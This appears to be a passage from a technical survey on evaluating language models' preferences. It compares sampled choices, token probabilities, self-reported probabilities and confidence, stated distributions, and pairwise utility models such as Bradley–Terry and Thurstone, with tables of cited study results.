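| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

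Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models are less incoherent when they reason. The pass rates support this for the three GPT-5.4 models, but the gains were small for Opus and Nemotron, and GLM-4.5 did worse. The prompt also changed, telling the model to reply with only a letter when reasoning was off and to take its time and reason when it was on.

The last two columns suggest another explanation for some of the gains. A model also passes if it picks the same side in all 20 comparisons, however good the statement is, because its choice rate never falls. If reasoning pushes more choice rates to 0% or 100%, the pass rate can rise without the model becoming more sensitive to what it is choosing. The share of cases with a reliable trend fell in all six models, as this explanation predicts. Testing it would require counting the passing cases in which the choice rate never changed.

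Reasoning rarely reversed moral judgments in a study by Madur (2026), *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*. He gave five models 100 scenarios and collected three replies to each with reasoning and three without. The majority verdict changed in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. The ethical theory that a model named as the basis for its verdict changed more often, in 9% to 19% of scenarios.

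These rates can't be used to rank the models by how much reasoning affects their answers, because Claude averaged 33 reasoning tokens per call while Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639, and Gemini's reasoning was only reduced in the "off" condition. The rates would also usually miss a shift from, say, 95% to 70% in favour of a verdict, because the majority of three replies would stay the same.

*HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether agents will give something up to avoid driving over animals. Without a moral instruction, switching reasoning off raised the rate at which models killed animals by at most 8 percentage points, but the rates were already above 90% and had little room to rise. When the prompt included a moral instruction, more reasoning led some models to spare more animals, often only beyond a certain amount, but made no difference to Claude Opus 4.8. The effect of reasoning therefore depended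 on both the instructions and the model.

For the GPT-6 models that return logprobs only with reasoning off, an evaluator can compare the probabilities from that mode with counts of the model's replies to the same questions with reasoning on. If the two results differ by more than sampling error, the counts are the better guide to what the model chooses when it reasons.

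## Can a model report its own probabilities?

An evaluator needs about 100 replies to estimate a hidden probability of 0.8 to within 0.08, but can ask the model for the number in one call. The evaluator can ask how likely the model is to choose metaphors over sorting, how sure it is of an answer, or what share of 100 people would pick each option. This method works with any API because the reply is ordinary text, but the number's usefulness depends on what it is meant to describe.

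Suppose a model reports 70% confidence that river A is longer than river B. An evaluator could compare this figure with three others: the share of the model's own replies that name A, which might be 95%; the share of its answers given with 70% confidence that are correct, which might be 70%; and the share of the public who think A is longer, which might be 55%. The model's 70% would then be well calibrated as a chance of being correct, but wrong as an estimate of how often the model names A or how many people think A is longer.

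A choice between metaphors and sorting has no correct answer, so the evaluator can compare the probability a model states only with the model's own choices or with what people would choose.

### Do reports match the model's own probabilities?

Hu and Levy tested whether a model can report its own probabilities by measuring them in two ways. In the direct method, they gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and read the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. In the prompted method, they quoted the same words, asked which word was most likely to come next, and read the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the answer. A model that could do this perfectly would give the same numbers both times.

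The study tested three Flan-T5 models, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The models predicted the last word of 606 sentences and chose between two endings for 395 others, such as whether an archer released an "arrow" or an "interview". They also judged the grammar of sentences one at a time and in pairs. In nearly every comparison, direct probabilities gave the right answer at least as often as prompted ones. The two methods agreed less when the question was less like plain next-word prediction.

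This test gave prompting an advantage, because Hu and Levy also read the probabilities of the prompted answers. An evaluator who saw only the text would have had a less precise report. In a small follow-up with pairs of Mandarin sentences, though, prompting did better than direct measurement. GPT-3.5 picked the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time when asked, but gave it the higher probability only 60% of the time.

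Close agreement between the two methods wouldn't show that a model has special access to its own probabilities. Models trained on similar text assign similar probabilities, so an answer based on general knowledge of English would roughly match any of these models' probabilities. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) therefore tested whether a model's reports match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

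They used 21 open-weight models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including copies that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. For two sentences S₁ and S₂ that differ in one feature, the direct margin is:

direct margin = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The reported margin is the logprob of the answer that picks S₁ minus the logprob of the answer that picks S₂, averaged over both orders. The researchers correlated each model's reported margins with its own direct margins and with those of every other model. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its reported margins should correlate more strongly with its own direct margins than with those of a near-copy.

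The first experiment used 294 sentence pairs that had produced some disagreement. The correlation between reported and direct margins never exceeded 0.25, even within one model, so the reports explained at most about 6% of the variation in the direct margins. A model's reports matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a copy with a different random start. When Song and colleagues adjusted for how similar two models' direct margins were, a model's reports matched its own margins slightly less well than expected.

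One objection is that the prompts in this experiment were about grammar. A grammatical sentence can still be one the model would hardly ever write, so an accurate answer about grammar need not match the sentence's probability. This objection applies less to the second experiment, where the prompts were about which of two words better continued a text. The experiment used four sets of 1,000 items, two of which consisted of nonsense sentences and random strings of words. These two are the closest to a test of preference because they have no right answers. The models showed no special access to their own probabilities in any of the four sets, and the result was the same for the largest models alone.

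When asked about grammar, the largest models gave more accurate answers than judgements based on their direct probabilities, but these answers had not become better reports of the models' own probabilities.

A model's report of its probabilities can be useful even if the model has no access to them. If most models choose metaphors about 80% of the time, a model that guesses 80% from general knowledge will usually be close. The guess will be wrong for a model that differs from most others, for example because its developer trained an unusual preference into it. Evaluators have the most reason to measure preferences in these cases.

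### Training a behaviour into a model and then asking about it

Most evidence for self-access comes from models that researchers trained further before questioning them. Song and colleagues discuss two such studies from 2025. In the first, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own replies to a given prompt, such as the second character. These models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same facts could predict it.

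Song and colleagues raise two objections. The models had been trained to predict themselves, so the result doesn't show that models without this training can do it. The other models also differed in training data and general tendencies, which could make them worse predictors even if no model had special access to itself. Song and colleagues used a near-identical copy of the model to control for such differences, but this study had no such copy.

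In the second study, Betley and colleagues trained models to show a specific behaviour, such as writing insecure code, then asked the models about themselves. The models could describe what they had learned, for example by saying that their code was insecure. Song and colleagues suggest that the original training text may already have linked unsafe code to descriptions of people or programs that produce it. Training on the code could then have made such descriptions more likely without the model examining its own behaviour.

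Assigning a preference at random would avoid this problem. Researchers could train one copy of a model to choose metaphors 80% of the time and another to choose them 30% of the time, using a coin flip to decide which copy gets which rate. They would train on the choices alone, with no description of them, and then ask each copy how often it chooses metaphors and how often the other copy does. The copies could not work out which rate each had received from links in the original training text. If each copy's report of itself followed its own rate, that would be good evidence of self-access.

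Such an experiment would also test whether models can report how strong their preferences are. If a model correctly states that "the code I write is insecure", an evaluator learns which way its behaviour leans but not how often it writes insecure code. The evaluator needs that rate to substitute for a hidden probability.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger closed models might do better than those they tested. Evaluators can't read the direct margins of most of those models, but they could run a similar comparison with sampling frequencies. They would ask two closely related models to predict their own choices, sample both models' actual choices, and check whether each model's predictions fit its own choices better than the other's.

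### Which stated confidence best predicts correct answers?

Models are better at estimating whether an answer is correct. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods for estimating uncertainty that need only a model's text. It tested them on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, using 500 questions from each dataset. The results below come from three datasets with free-text answers: TriviaQA (general knowledge), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and CoQA (conversational questions about a passage).

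The researchers tested four prompts that ask for answers and confidence together in a single reply. In the first and simplest, the model reasons, answers and gives its confidence as a number. In the second, it gives two candidate answers with a confidence for each. The third asks for a stated distribution, in which the model lists several candidates plus "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to one. The fourth asks for confidence in words, which the researchers convert to numbers.

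The stated distribution did best, with an average AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.746 for two candidates, 0.722 for a single number and 0.698 for words. It was also the best calibrated. To measure calibration, Wang and Zhang grouped answers with similar confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The average gap was 14 percentage points for stated distributions, 23 for single numbers and 25 for words.

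Listing alternative answers probably helps because it forces the model to divide its confidence among them. The effect was clearest for Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, where only about a quarter of its answers were right. When the model gave a single number, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 64 points, which implies an average confidence of about 91%. When it gave a probability for each possible answer it listed, the gap was 20 points.

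Sampling methods measure how much several replies agree. One of the best was SelfCheckGPT, which uses a small language model to check whether sampled replies contradict the main answer. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three datasets. Methods that use repeated replies drew five samples at a temperature of 1.

| Model | One stated number | One stated distribution | Five stated distributions | SelfCheckGPT, five samples |
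|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.728 | 0.765 | 0.826 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.665 | 0.750 | 0.829 | 0.789 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.726 | 0.754 | 0.837 | 0.791 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.766 | 0.817 | 0.809 | 0.750 |
| Average | 0.722 | 0.771 | 0.825 | 0.783 |

SelfCheckGPT predicted correctness better than a single stated distribution for three of the models, but clearly worse for GPT-5-mini. Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini may word the same answer in more ways, which makes agreement harder to detect. Semantic entropy, which groups samples by meaning, averaged 0.761, slightly below a single stated distribution. Such small differences are uncertain, because an AUROC based on 500 questions has a standard error of about 0.02 when 70% of the answers are right.

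Averaging the confidence from five stated distributions beat SelfCheckGPT for all four models. One likely reason is that each distribution follows different written reasoning, so the average reflects both the confidence stated each time and how often the reasoning led to the same answer. An evaluator who already plans to sample several replies should therefore ask for a confidence distribution in each.

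However, repeated sampling can make calibration worse on easy questions. GPT-5-mini got about 95% of CoQA questions right, and the confidence it gave in a single reply was off by only 1 point on average. Averaging over five replies raised the gap to 11 points because a few inconsistent replies lowered its confidence too much. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gave 95% confidence every time would be well calibrated on these questions, but its confidence wouldn't help identify the wrong answers.

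Two methods that combined stated confidence with agreement between replies also did well. SteerConf uses prompts that ask the model to be anything from very cautious to very confident, then scores an answer higher if the answer and its stated confidence stay the same across prompts. It had the highest average AUROC, 0.826. But the most cautious prompts made GPT-5-mini far too unsure, and on CoQA its final confidence was off by 44 points. A model's stated confidence can therefore depend heavily on how cautious or confident the prompt asks it to be.

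DiNCo, the other method, checks whether a model also reports high confidence in rival answers. Suppose a model assigns 90% to one answer and 80% to an incompatible one when asked about each separately. In the simplest case, DiNCo divides 0.9 by the total of 1.7 and gets 0.53. It then averages this with a measure of agreement between samples. An evaluator can run the same check on a preference by asking the model in separate conversations how likely it is to choose metaphors and how likely it is to choose sorting. If the answers are 80% and 60%, they add up to more than 100%, so at least one must be wrong.

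None of these scores shows that a model can report its output probabilities. If a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question but says it is 30% sure, its low confidence is useful for predicting the error. But 30% is far too low as a report of its output probability, because the model gives that answer every time.

### What numbers do words of confidence stand for?

Models often express uncertainty in words without being asked for a number. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 such expressions, ten times per expression. They compared the models' numbers with averages from 20 studies of people.

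The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave similar numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was on "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People also disagree with each other about this word, with some placing it near 0 and others near 50. For most other expressions, the models also gave somewhat higher numbers than people did.

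The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. Most models gave roughly the original number, but a few did no better than chance. Asking models to explain their numbers made each model more consistent but increased the differences between models.

These differences can mislead an evaluator who compares models by the words they use. Two models could both describe the same choice as "possible" even if one uses the word for 35% and the other for 55%. Asking for numbers avoids having to convert words into probabilities. If a model has answered in words, the evaluator should ask that model what probability each word stands for and check that its answers are consistent, instead of applying one table of values to every model. Petridis and colleagues tested the words in isolation, so a word's meaning might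 still change with the subject.

### Can a model state how opinions are spread?

Researchers also ask models to estimate how a group of people would answer a survey question. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three ways to get such an estimate:

- **Token probabilities.** They read the probability of each answer label as the next token.
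- **A simulated sample.** They told the model to write 30 answers in one reply, as if 30 members of the group had responded.
- **A stated distribution.** They asked the model for the percentage of the group that would choose each answer.

The first experiment used a biased coin. The prompt gave the probability of heads and told the model to simulate a flip. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the token "H" should have a probability of 0.7. The token probabilities were often far from the right value, even though the prompt gave it. The model's results were much closer when it wrote out 30 flips or stated the probability.

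This shows that a model can report a distribution correctly without sampling from it accurately, so a reported probability may not describe the model's own output. If a model reports a 70% chance of heads but writes "H" in 99% of its replies, the 70% describes the coin, not how often the model writes "H".

Meister and colleagues then tested five models on political and social surveys and on a new survey about which books people would like to read. The prompts described a group, such as Democrats, and some included real results from similar questions. The table shows the average total variation distance from the real answers, where 0 is a perfect match.

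| Model | Stated distribution | 30 simulated answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | Not reported |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | Not reported |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Stated distributions were the most accurate for every model. Token probabilities were less accurate than giving each answer an equal share, which would have had an error of 0.363, because they put nearly all the weight on one or two answers. Temperature scaling reduced GPT-4's error to 0.273 but barely changed Llama's, which was still 0.469.

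The researchers call the difference between stating a distribution and producing a sample from it the knowledge-to-simulation gap:

gap = (error of the simulated sample / error of the stated distribution) − 1

The gap was 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21% for GPT-4 and 44% for Claude Opus. Part of it is noise, because even 30 perfect draws from the real answers would have an average error of 0.115. If this noise combines with a model's other errors as independent random errors do, it would raise GPT-4's error from 0.229 to about 0.256. That would explain roughly half of GPT-4's gap and a little more than a quarter of Claude Opus's. The model also gave all 30 answers in one reply, where it could see its earlier answers, so they are not equivalent to 30 separate calls.

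A model's stated distributions are more accurate than its token probabilities, but they can still be inaccurate. On two of the three surveys, GPT-4's stated distributions had an error of 0.204, compared with 0.250 for people guessing how others would answer. Meister and colleagues point out that nobody would base social science on such guesses.

The poor scores for token probabilities are also weak evidence about whether those probabilities describe the model. Suppose a model picks answer A with probability 0.98 while 60% of Democrats choose A. The token probability misses public opinion by 38 points, but it may exactly match how often the model answers A. The study is good evidence for asking a model to state a distribution when the goal is to estimate other people's opinions, but it doesn't test whether a stated distribution reveals the model's own preferences.

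### Does a stated distribution show the model's own preference?

Researchers use stated distributions for both purposes. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) cites the results from Meister and colleagues as a reason to treat stated distributions as the models' own opinions. The paper compares these distributions with answers from the World Values Survey. In one condition, the prompt didn't tell the model to speak for any country, so it is at least natural to read the answer as the model's view.

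Their language experiment supports the opposite conclusion. When they translated the prompts from English into Chinese without naming a group, the average similarity to Chinese respondents across eight models rose from 0.812 to 0.837, where 1 is a perfect match. Across ten countries and several types of prompt, switching to the local language brought the models closer to local opinion in more than 82% of cases. This is easy to explain if a stated distribution is an estimate of what people say, because the language hints at which people the question is about. A model could also have different preferences in different languages, but then its answers in English would not be a stable measure of what it prefers.

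A more direct test is whether a stated distribution predicts what the model chooses. Huang, Diggans and colleagues compared the two in a pilot with Llama 3.3 70B. They asked the model for a single destination from Indianapolis 300 times, and they also asked it to assign probabilities to 300 airports in one reply. They repeated the probability request 20 times at a temperature of 0.2 and 18 times at 1.0.

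| Method | Temperature | Airports named | Share of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single choices | 0.2 | 1 | 100% |
| Single choices | 1.0 | 2 | 100% |
| Stated distribution | 0.2 | 35 | 58% |
| Stated distribution | 1.0 | 34 | 46% |

The gap, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, was 0.64 at the lower temperature and 0.61 at the higher one. This divergence compares each of two distributions with their average, and here it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

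All of the single choices at a temperature of 0.2 were O'Hare, so a divergence of 0.64 means that the stated distribution gave O'Hare only about 18%. Temperature alone can't explain the gap. If O'Hare had an 18% chance at a temperature of 1, about 54 of the 300 single choices at that temperature would have been O'Hare, but about 291 were. The stated distribution therefore badly misreported the model's own choices.

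Huang, Diggans and colleagues interpret single choices as the model's best guess and stated distributions as its beliefs about all the options. Their main prompts described a traveller of a certain age and education and asked for that traveller's preferences, which supports reading the answers as beliefs about other people. Changing the traveller's age shifted the distribution almost as much as replacing the 70B model with a 405B one.

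The stated distributions may be beliefs about where real travellers go, but the 70B and 405B models gave the same most likely destination for only 30% of the traveller descriptions. Two models with accurate beliefs should have agreed more often, so if the distributions are beliefs, at least one model's must often be wrong. The disagreement could also reflect each model's own preferences. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't compare the distributions with real travel data.

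A model's stated distribution might also describe graded preferences that its choices don't show. For example, a model might rate O'Hare only slightly above other airports and still choose it nearly every time. The stated numbers would then measure how strongly the model favours each option rather than how often it chooses that option. But an evaluator would need separate evidence for this, such as the numbers predicting what the model gives up to get one option instead of another. Without that evidence, the evaluator can't rule out that the model made up plausible numbers.

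The pilot covers one model, one departure airport and one kind of choice, so the size of the gap may differ for a choice between two tasks. The gap is still a clear reason not to replace counts of a model's choices with a distribution it states. Until studies show that a model's stated numbers match its choices, it is safer to assume that the numbers describe the people or situation in the prompt.

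To test whether a model can report its own probabilities, evaluators could ask it what percentage of people would choose metaphors, ask in a separate conversation how often it would choose them itself, and then count its choices in 100 replies. If the two answers match each other but not the count, the model is probably giving a general estimate instead of a report about itself. If its answers about itself track the counts across 20 or 30 varied choices, and track them better than a related model's answers do, evaluators have some reason to use its answers for similar choices without sampling each one. Reports that fail this test may still help a second model predict the counts, but evaluators shouldn't use them alone in place of the hidden probabilities.

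## Can choices between pairs reveal how strong a preference is?

A model that misreports how often it chooses metaphors may still be consistent when it has to choose between two tasks. Evaluators can give it many such choices and use the results to place all the tasks on one scale. The distance between two tasks should then show how strongly the model prefers one to the other.

### From win rates to utility scores

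In a forced choice, the prompt offers two options and requires the model to pick one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model also used to rank chess players, gives each option a utility score u and predicts choices from the difference between scores:

P(X over Y) = σ(u_X − u_Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_X − u_Y)))

Only differences matter, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction.

Suppose a model chooses inventing metaphors over sorting names 80% of the time, and sorting names over proofreading a contract 70% of the time. The score differences are ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.386 and ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.847, which add up to about 2.23. The model should therefore choose metaphors over proofreading about 90% of the time, since σ(2.23) ≈ 0.90. Multiplying the odds gives the same result, because 4 to 1 times 2.33 to 1 is 9.33 to 1, or about 90%.

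Each score difference is an estimate of the logit margin for that pair. But every pair has its own prompt, and the softmax formula doesn't guarantee that margins from different prompts add up. When the evaluator compares metaphors with proofreading directly, metaphors might win only 60% of the time. Evaluators can test whether margins add up by leaving some pairs out of the fit and predicting them. Jaipersaud and Creager's scales for goals and harms passed this kind of test only in part, explaining 56% of the variation in held-out logit margins.

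The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed an older model in 1927. It adds normally distributed noise to each option's average score, μ, and picks the option with the higher total:

P(X over Y) = Φ( (μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ_X and σ_Y are the amounts of noise. With equal noise for every option, Thurstone's model predicts 91% in the example, so it usually makes little difference which model an evaluator uses. Thurstone's model can also give each option its own amount of noise, which suits options whose appeal varies a lot between replies.

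Asking the model to rank the full list takes fewer prompts than asking about each pair, because one ranking of ten tasks orders all 45 pairs. But a single ranking doesn't show how strong the preferences are. It also can't contain a cycle, even if the model would choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X in separate prompts.

### When one option always wins

If a model picks metaphors over sorting in ten out of ten replies, those replies don't determine how strong the preference is. The chance of it picking metaphors all ten times is 62% if the margin in log-odds is 3, 98% if it is 6 and 99.9% if it is 9. A larger margin always fits the replies better, so the best estimate is infinite, whereas a logprob would give a finite margin.

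Evaluators can avoid infinite scores by adding fictional results. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, had eight models each make 20,000 choices between pairs drawn from 200 films, then added small fractions of a win so that undefeated films would get finite scores. The estimated strength of a preference then depends on the fraction the evaluator picks. For a single pair, adding half a win to each side turns a 10–0 record into 10.5–0.5, a margin of 3.0, while adding a tenth of a win gives a margin of 4.6.

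Comparisons with other options are more informative. If metaphors beat a third task in 8 of 10 replies and that task beats sorting in 9 of 10, the odds multiply to 36 to 1, which implies that metaphors beat sorting about 97% of the time. This estimate depends entirely on the assumption that margins add across pairs, since nobody has seen sorting beat metaphors. Choices between closely matched options are the most informative. One choice between two equally attractive options provides as much information about the margin as roughly 25 choices in which one option wins 99% of the time.

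Low temperatures make it harder to tell how strong a preference is. Jee and Shaw used a temperature of 0, so repeating a question would show which film the model favours but not by how much. A film's score depends on which other films it beats, so a film that narrowly beats all its rivals could get a very high score.

### Correcting for the order of the options

Suppose X has a margin of 2.0 over Y when it comes first and −0.4 when it comes second. If d is the preference for X and b is the advantage of coming first, then:

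d + b = 2.0

d − b = −0.4

The preference d is 0.8, the average of the two margins. The position effect b is 1.2, half the difference between them. Without the position effect, the model would choose X 69% of the time.

Evaluators who have only text often pool the choices from both orders instead. X wins 88% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, which averages to 64%. This converts to a margin of 0.58, not 0.8, because the logistic curve flattens towards 0 and 1. Coming first adds 19 percentage points to the 69% win rate that matches a margin of 0.8, while coming second subtracts 29.

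The table shows what happens to the same preference of 0.8 as the position effect grows.

| Position effect | X wins when first | X wins when second | Average | Margin from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 69% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 88% | 40% | 64% | 0.58 |
| 2.4 | 96% | 17% | 56% | 0.26 |
| 4.0 | 99% | 4% | 52% | 0.06 |

In the last row, a real preference looks almost exactly like indifference. An evaluator with logprobs can average the margins and recover 0.8 in every row. With text alone, the evaluator can convert the win rate for each order into a margin before averaging, but this fails when one order produces only wins. A better method is to fit all the pairs together with an extra term for position:

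P(X over Y, with X first) = σ(u_X − u_Y + b)

This works well if the position effect is about the same for every pair. If it varies, the scores will partly reflect that variation.

### How well does a single scale fit?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used pairwise choices to argue that language models have coherent values. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer and told it to answer only A or B. For most experiments, they ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, using both option orders. They then pooled the counts and fitted Thurstone's model with a separate amount of noise for each outcome. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, a program chose which pairs to ask about, favouring those whose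 outcomes had similar scores and few comparisons so far.

The fitted scores predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. In the largest models, less than 1% of sampled triples were cycles, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. The scores also stayed strongly correlated when the researchers changed the language, phrasing or option labels for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, or put the question after long software engineering logs.

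These results are good evidence that the larger models had a fairly stable order of preference on this kind of question. They are weaker evidence of how strong those preferences were, because the accuracy test counts only which option wins. Predictions of 55% and 99% that an option will win are equally correct if it does. The range of outcomes also makes cycles less likely, because many pairs are lopsided, such as a kayak against an asteroid.

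The most striking claims by Mazeika and colleagues are exchange rates between lives, which depend on how strong a model's preferences are. They fitted curves U(N) = a × ln(N) + b to the scores for saving N people from each country, and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If the curves for two countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate is exp(gap / a), where the gap is the difference between their values of b. With a slope of 0.5, a gap of 1.15 gives a rate of 10 to 1, but half that gap gives only 3.2 to 1. A moderate error in the scores can therefore change the exchange rate a lot.

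A model might also compare the options as two pieces of news, since it is asked which state of the world it prefers but isn't told that choosing one group means letting the other die. "Ten people in Norway are saved from cholera" is good news about those ten people, but it implies that Norway has a cholera problem. A model that ranks this below the same news from elsewhere doesn't necessarily value Norwegian lives less.

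Mazeika and colleagues also found that even strong models sometimes answered A whichever option came first. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000 and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. The researchers argue that the model expresses indifference by always answering A. They support this by showing that pooling the two orders made the fitted scores better at predicting held-out choices.

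But a constant bias towards A would produce the same pattern. The model favours A in both orders whenever the bias is larger than the preference, so its choice follows the content only once the preference is strong enough. Pooling would improve the fit in this case too, because it cancels most of the bias. In the $3,000 case, the margin between the money and the car is zero if the model is indifferent, but could be anywhere between −4 and 4 if the model has a bias of 4. Logprobs from both orders could show which explanation is right.

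*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests seven open-weight models for strong stochastic transitivity, a stricter condition than having no cycles. If X beats Y 80% of the time and Y beats Z 70% of the time, any statistical model that gives each option one score and uses the same noise distribution for all options implies that X beats Z at least 80% of the time. If X beat Z only 60% of the time, the preferences would violate this condition even though they contain no cycle.

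The study used 50 options from each of four sources: jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly every combination of model and source, violations were larger than chance could explain. They remained when the researchers kept the wording and the option order fixed.

This doesn't rule out the version of Thurstone's model in *Utility Engineering*, which lets noise differ between options. Suppose X has an average score of 1 and a noise level of 3, while Y and Z have averages of 0.8 and 0 and noise levels of 0.3. Y beats Z 97% of the time, but X beats Z only 63% of the time because X's score varies so much. These preferences violate the condition without forming a cycle. A real cycle would rule out both versions, and the study gives an example from GPT-OSS 20B. Asked whom a runaway car should kill, the model chose a male athlete over a male executive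 and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured the old woman over the athlete.

A mixture of several rankings could produce such a cycle. If a third of a model's replies follow the ranking XYZ, a third follow YZX and a third follow ZXY, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each two-thirds of the time. Mixtures of up to five rankings usually predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking did. In the moral dilemmas, one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B, while most of the other models needed several.

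Mixed rankings matter for measuring strength because a 60% win rate could come from one weak preference or from two strong preferences pointing in opposite directions. A single scale would show a weak preference in both cases. The finding of mixed rankings is compatible with the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering* because it came from a stricter test, the models tested were mostly smaller than the largest ones in that paper, and each source contained options of one kind.

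### What happens when a model can decline to choose?

A forced choice always produces a winner, even if the model has no preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters with 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They measured stated preferences by asking each model which of two values it preferred in the abstract. They measured revealed preferences by having it choose between actions in 3,000 moral dilemmas that set the same values against each other. They ranked the values in each set of answers and calculated the rank correlation between the two.

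The researchers ran each part both as a forced choice and with two extra answers, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". On the abstract questions, models chose one of the extra answers for 48.2% to 100% of pairs. Gemma 3 4B chose "Equal Preference" about 70% of the time.

The two rankings became much more similar when models could give neutral answers to the abstract questions but still had to choose in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Some of the disagreement between stated and revealed preferences in earlier studies may therefore have come from forcing models to choose between values they had ranked about equally.

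When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. This is weak evidence that the models act against their stated values, because Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, so a model that often declined to choose had few answers to build a ranking from. For example, 16 values make 120 pairs. If a model is neutral on 90% of the pairs in the abstract questions, only 12 decisive pairs remain, fewer than the minimum of 15 needed to connect all 16 values in one ranking.

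A neutral answer doesn't prove indifference. Developers train models to give balanced answers on contested subjects, and Jee and Shaw use forced choices to get around this habit. An evaluator can test whether a neutral answer reflects indifference by asking the same question with and without a neutral option. If a model says "Depends" but picks the same value across orders and wordings when it has to choose, it probably has a preference that its neutral answer doesn't show. If its forced choices change with the order, the neutral answer was probably accurate. The share of neutral answers is worth reporting next to the scores because a score difference of 0.8 means something different for a model that gives neutral answers when it can.

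### Changing the options

If better versions of an option have higher scores, they should beat any alternative at least as often as worse versions do. Ajayi and colleagues tested this with seven versions of each statement.

Across 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the average pass rate was 59.5%. When choosing between two versions of the same statement, models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average, but this often didn't carry over when they compared each version with something else. Larger models weren't consistently more coherent, as GPT-5.4 mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning.

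The pass rate understates the models' coherence, however, because a single dip anywhere fails the whole case. Ajayi and colleagues give the example of a win rate that rises from 0.10 to 0.90 but fails because it dips once from 0.50 to 0.48. On average, a curve that never changes direction explained 93% of the variation in win rates. A version's desirability also helped predict held-out choices, with an AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.664 after the researchers shuffled the order of the versions.

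The way the researchers measured win rates also affected the results, because a coarser measurement can make a model look more coherent. The GLM-4.5 base model, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions, had the lowest pass rate, at 10.1%, yet its win rates followed a one-directional curve more closely than those of almost any other model. The researchers scored this model with token probabilities, so a dip of 0.001 was probably enough to fail a case. For the other models, they counted 20 answers at temperature 0, where most win rates should be close to 0, one half or 1. Small dips then disappear, and ties count as passes.

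The pass rate also depended on the subject, so the strict test doesn't account for all the failures. Without reasoning, the rate averaged 68% for statements about life and species but 38% for those about personal freedom. Consistent preferences about saving lives therefore don't guarantee the same consistency on other subjects.

### Changing the question

Choice frequencies measure how reliably a model picks an option, not how much it values the difference. A model might choose $101 over $100 99% of the time, a log-odds margin of 4.6, although the extra dollar is worth very little. If it preferred each extra dollar this reliably up to $200, the margins would add up to 460, but the model might be almost indifferent between $150 and a bicycle. No single scale can fit all these choices, and the error comes from treating an easy choice as a strong preference.

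An evaluator can also measure strength in money. GPT-4o preferred a car to $1,000 but preferred $10,000 to the car, so it values the car at between $1,000 and $10,000. The evaluator could narrow this range by raising the amount until the choice changes, and could do the same for other options. Comparing the amounts would show how much more the model values one option than another. The evaluator could also ask the model for the amount directly, but that requires the model to give consistent numbers.

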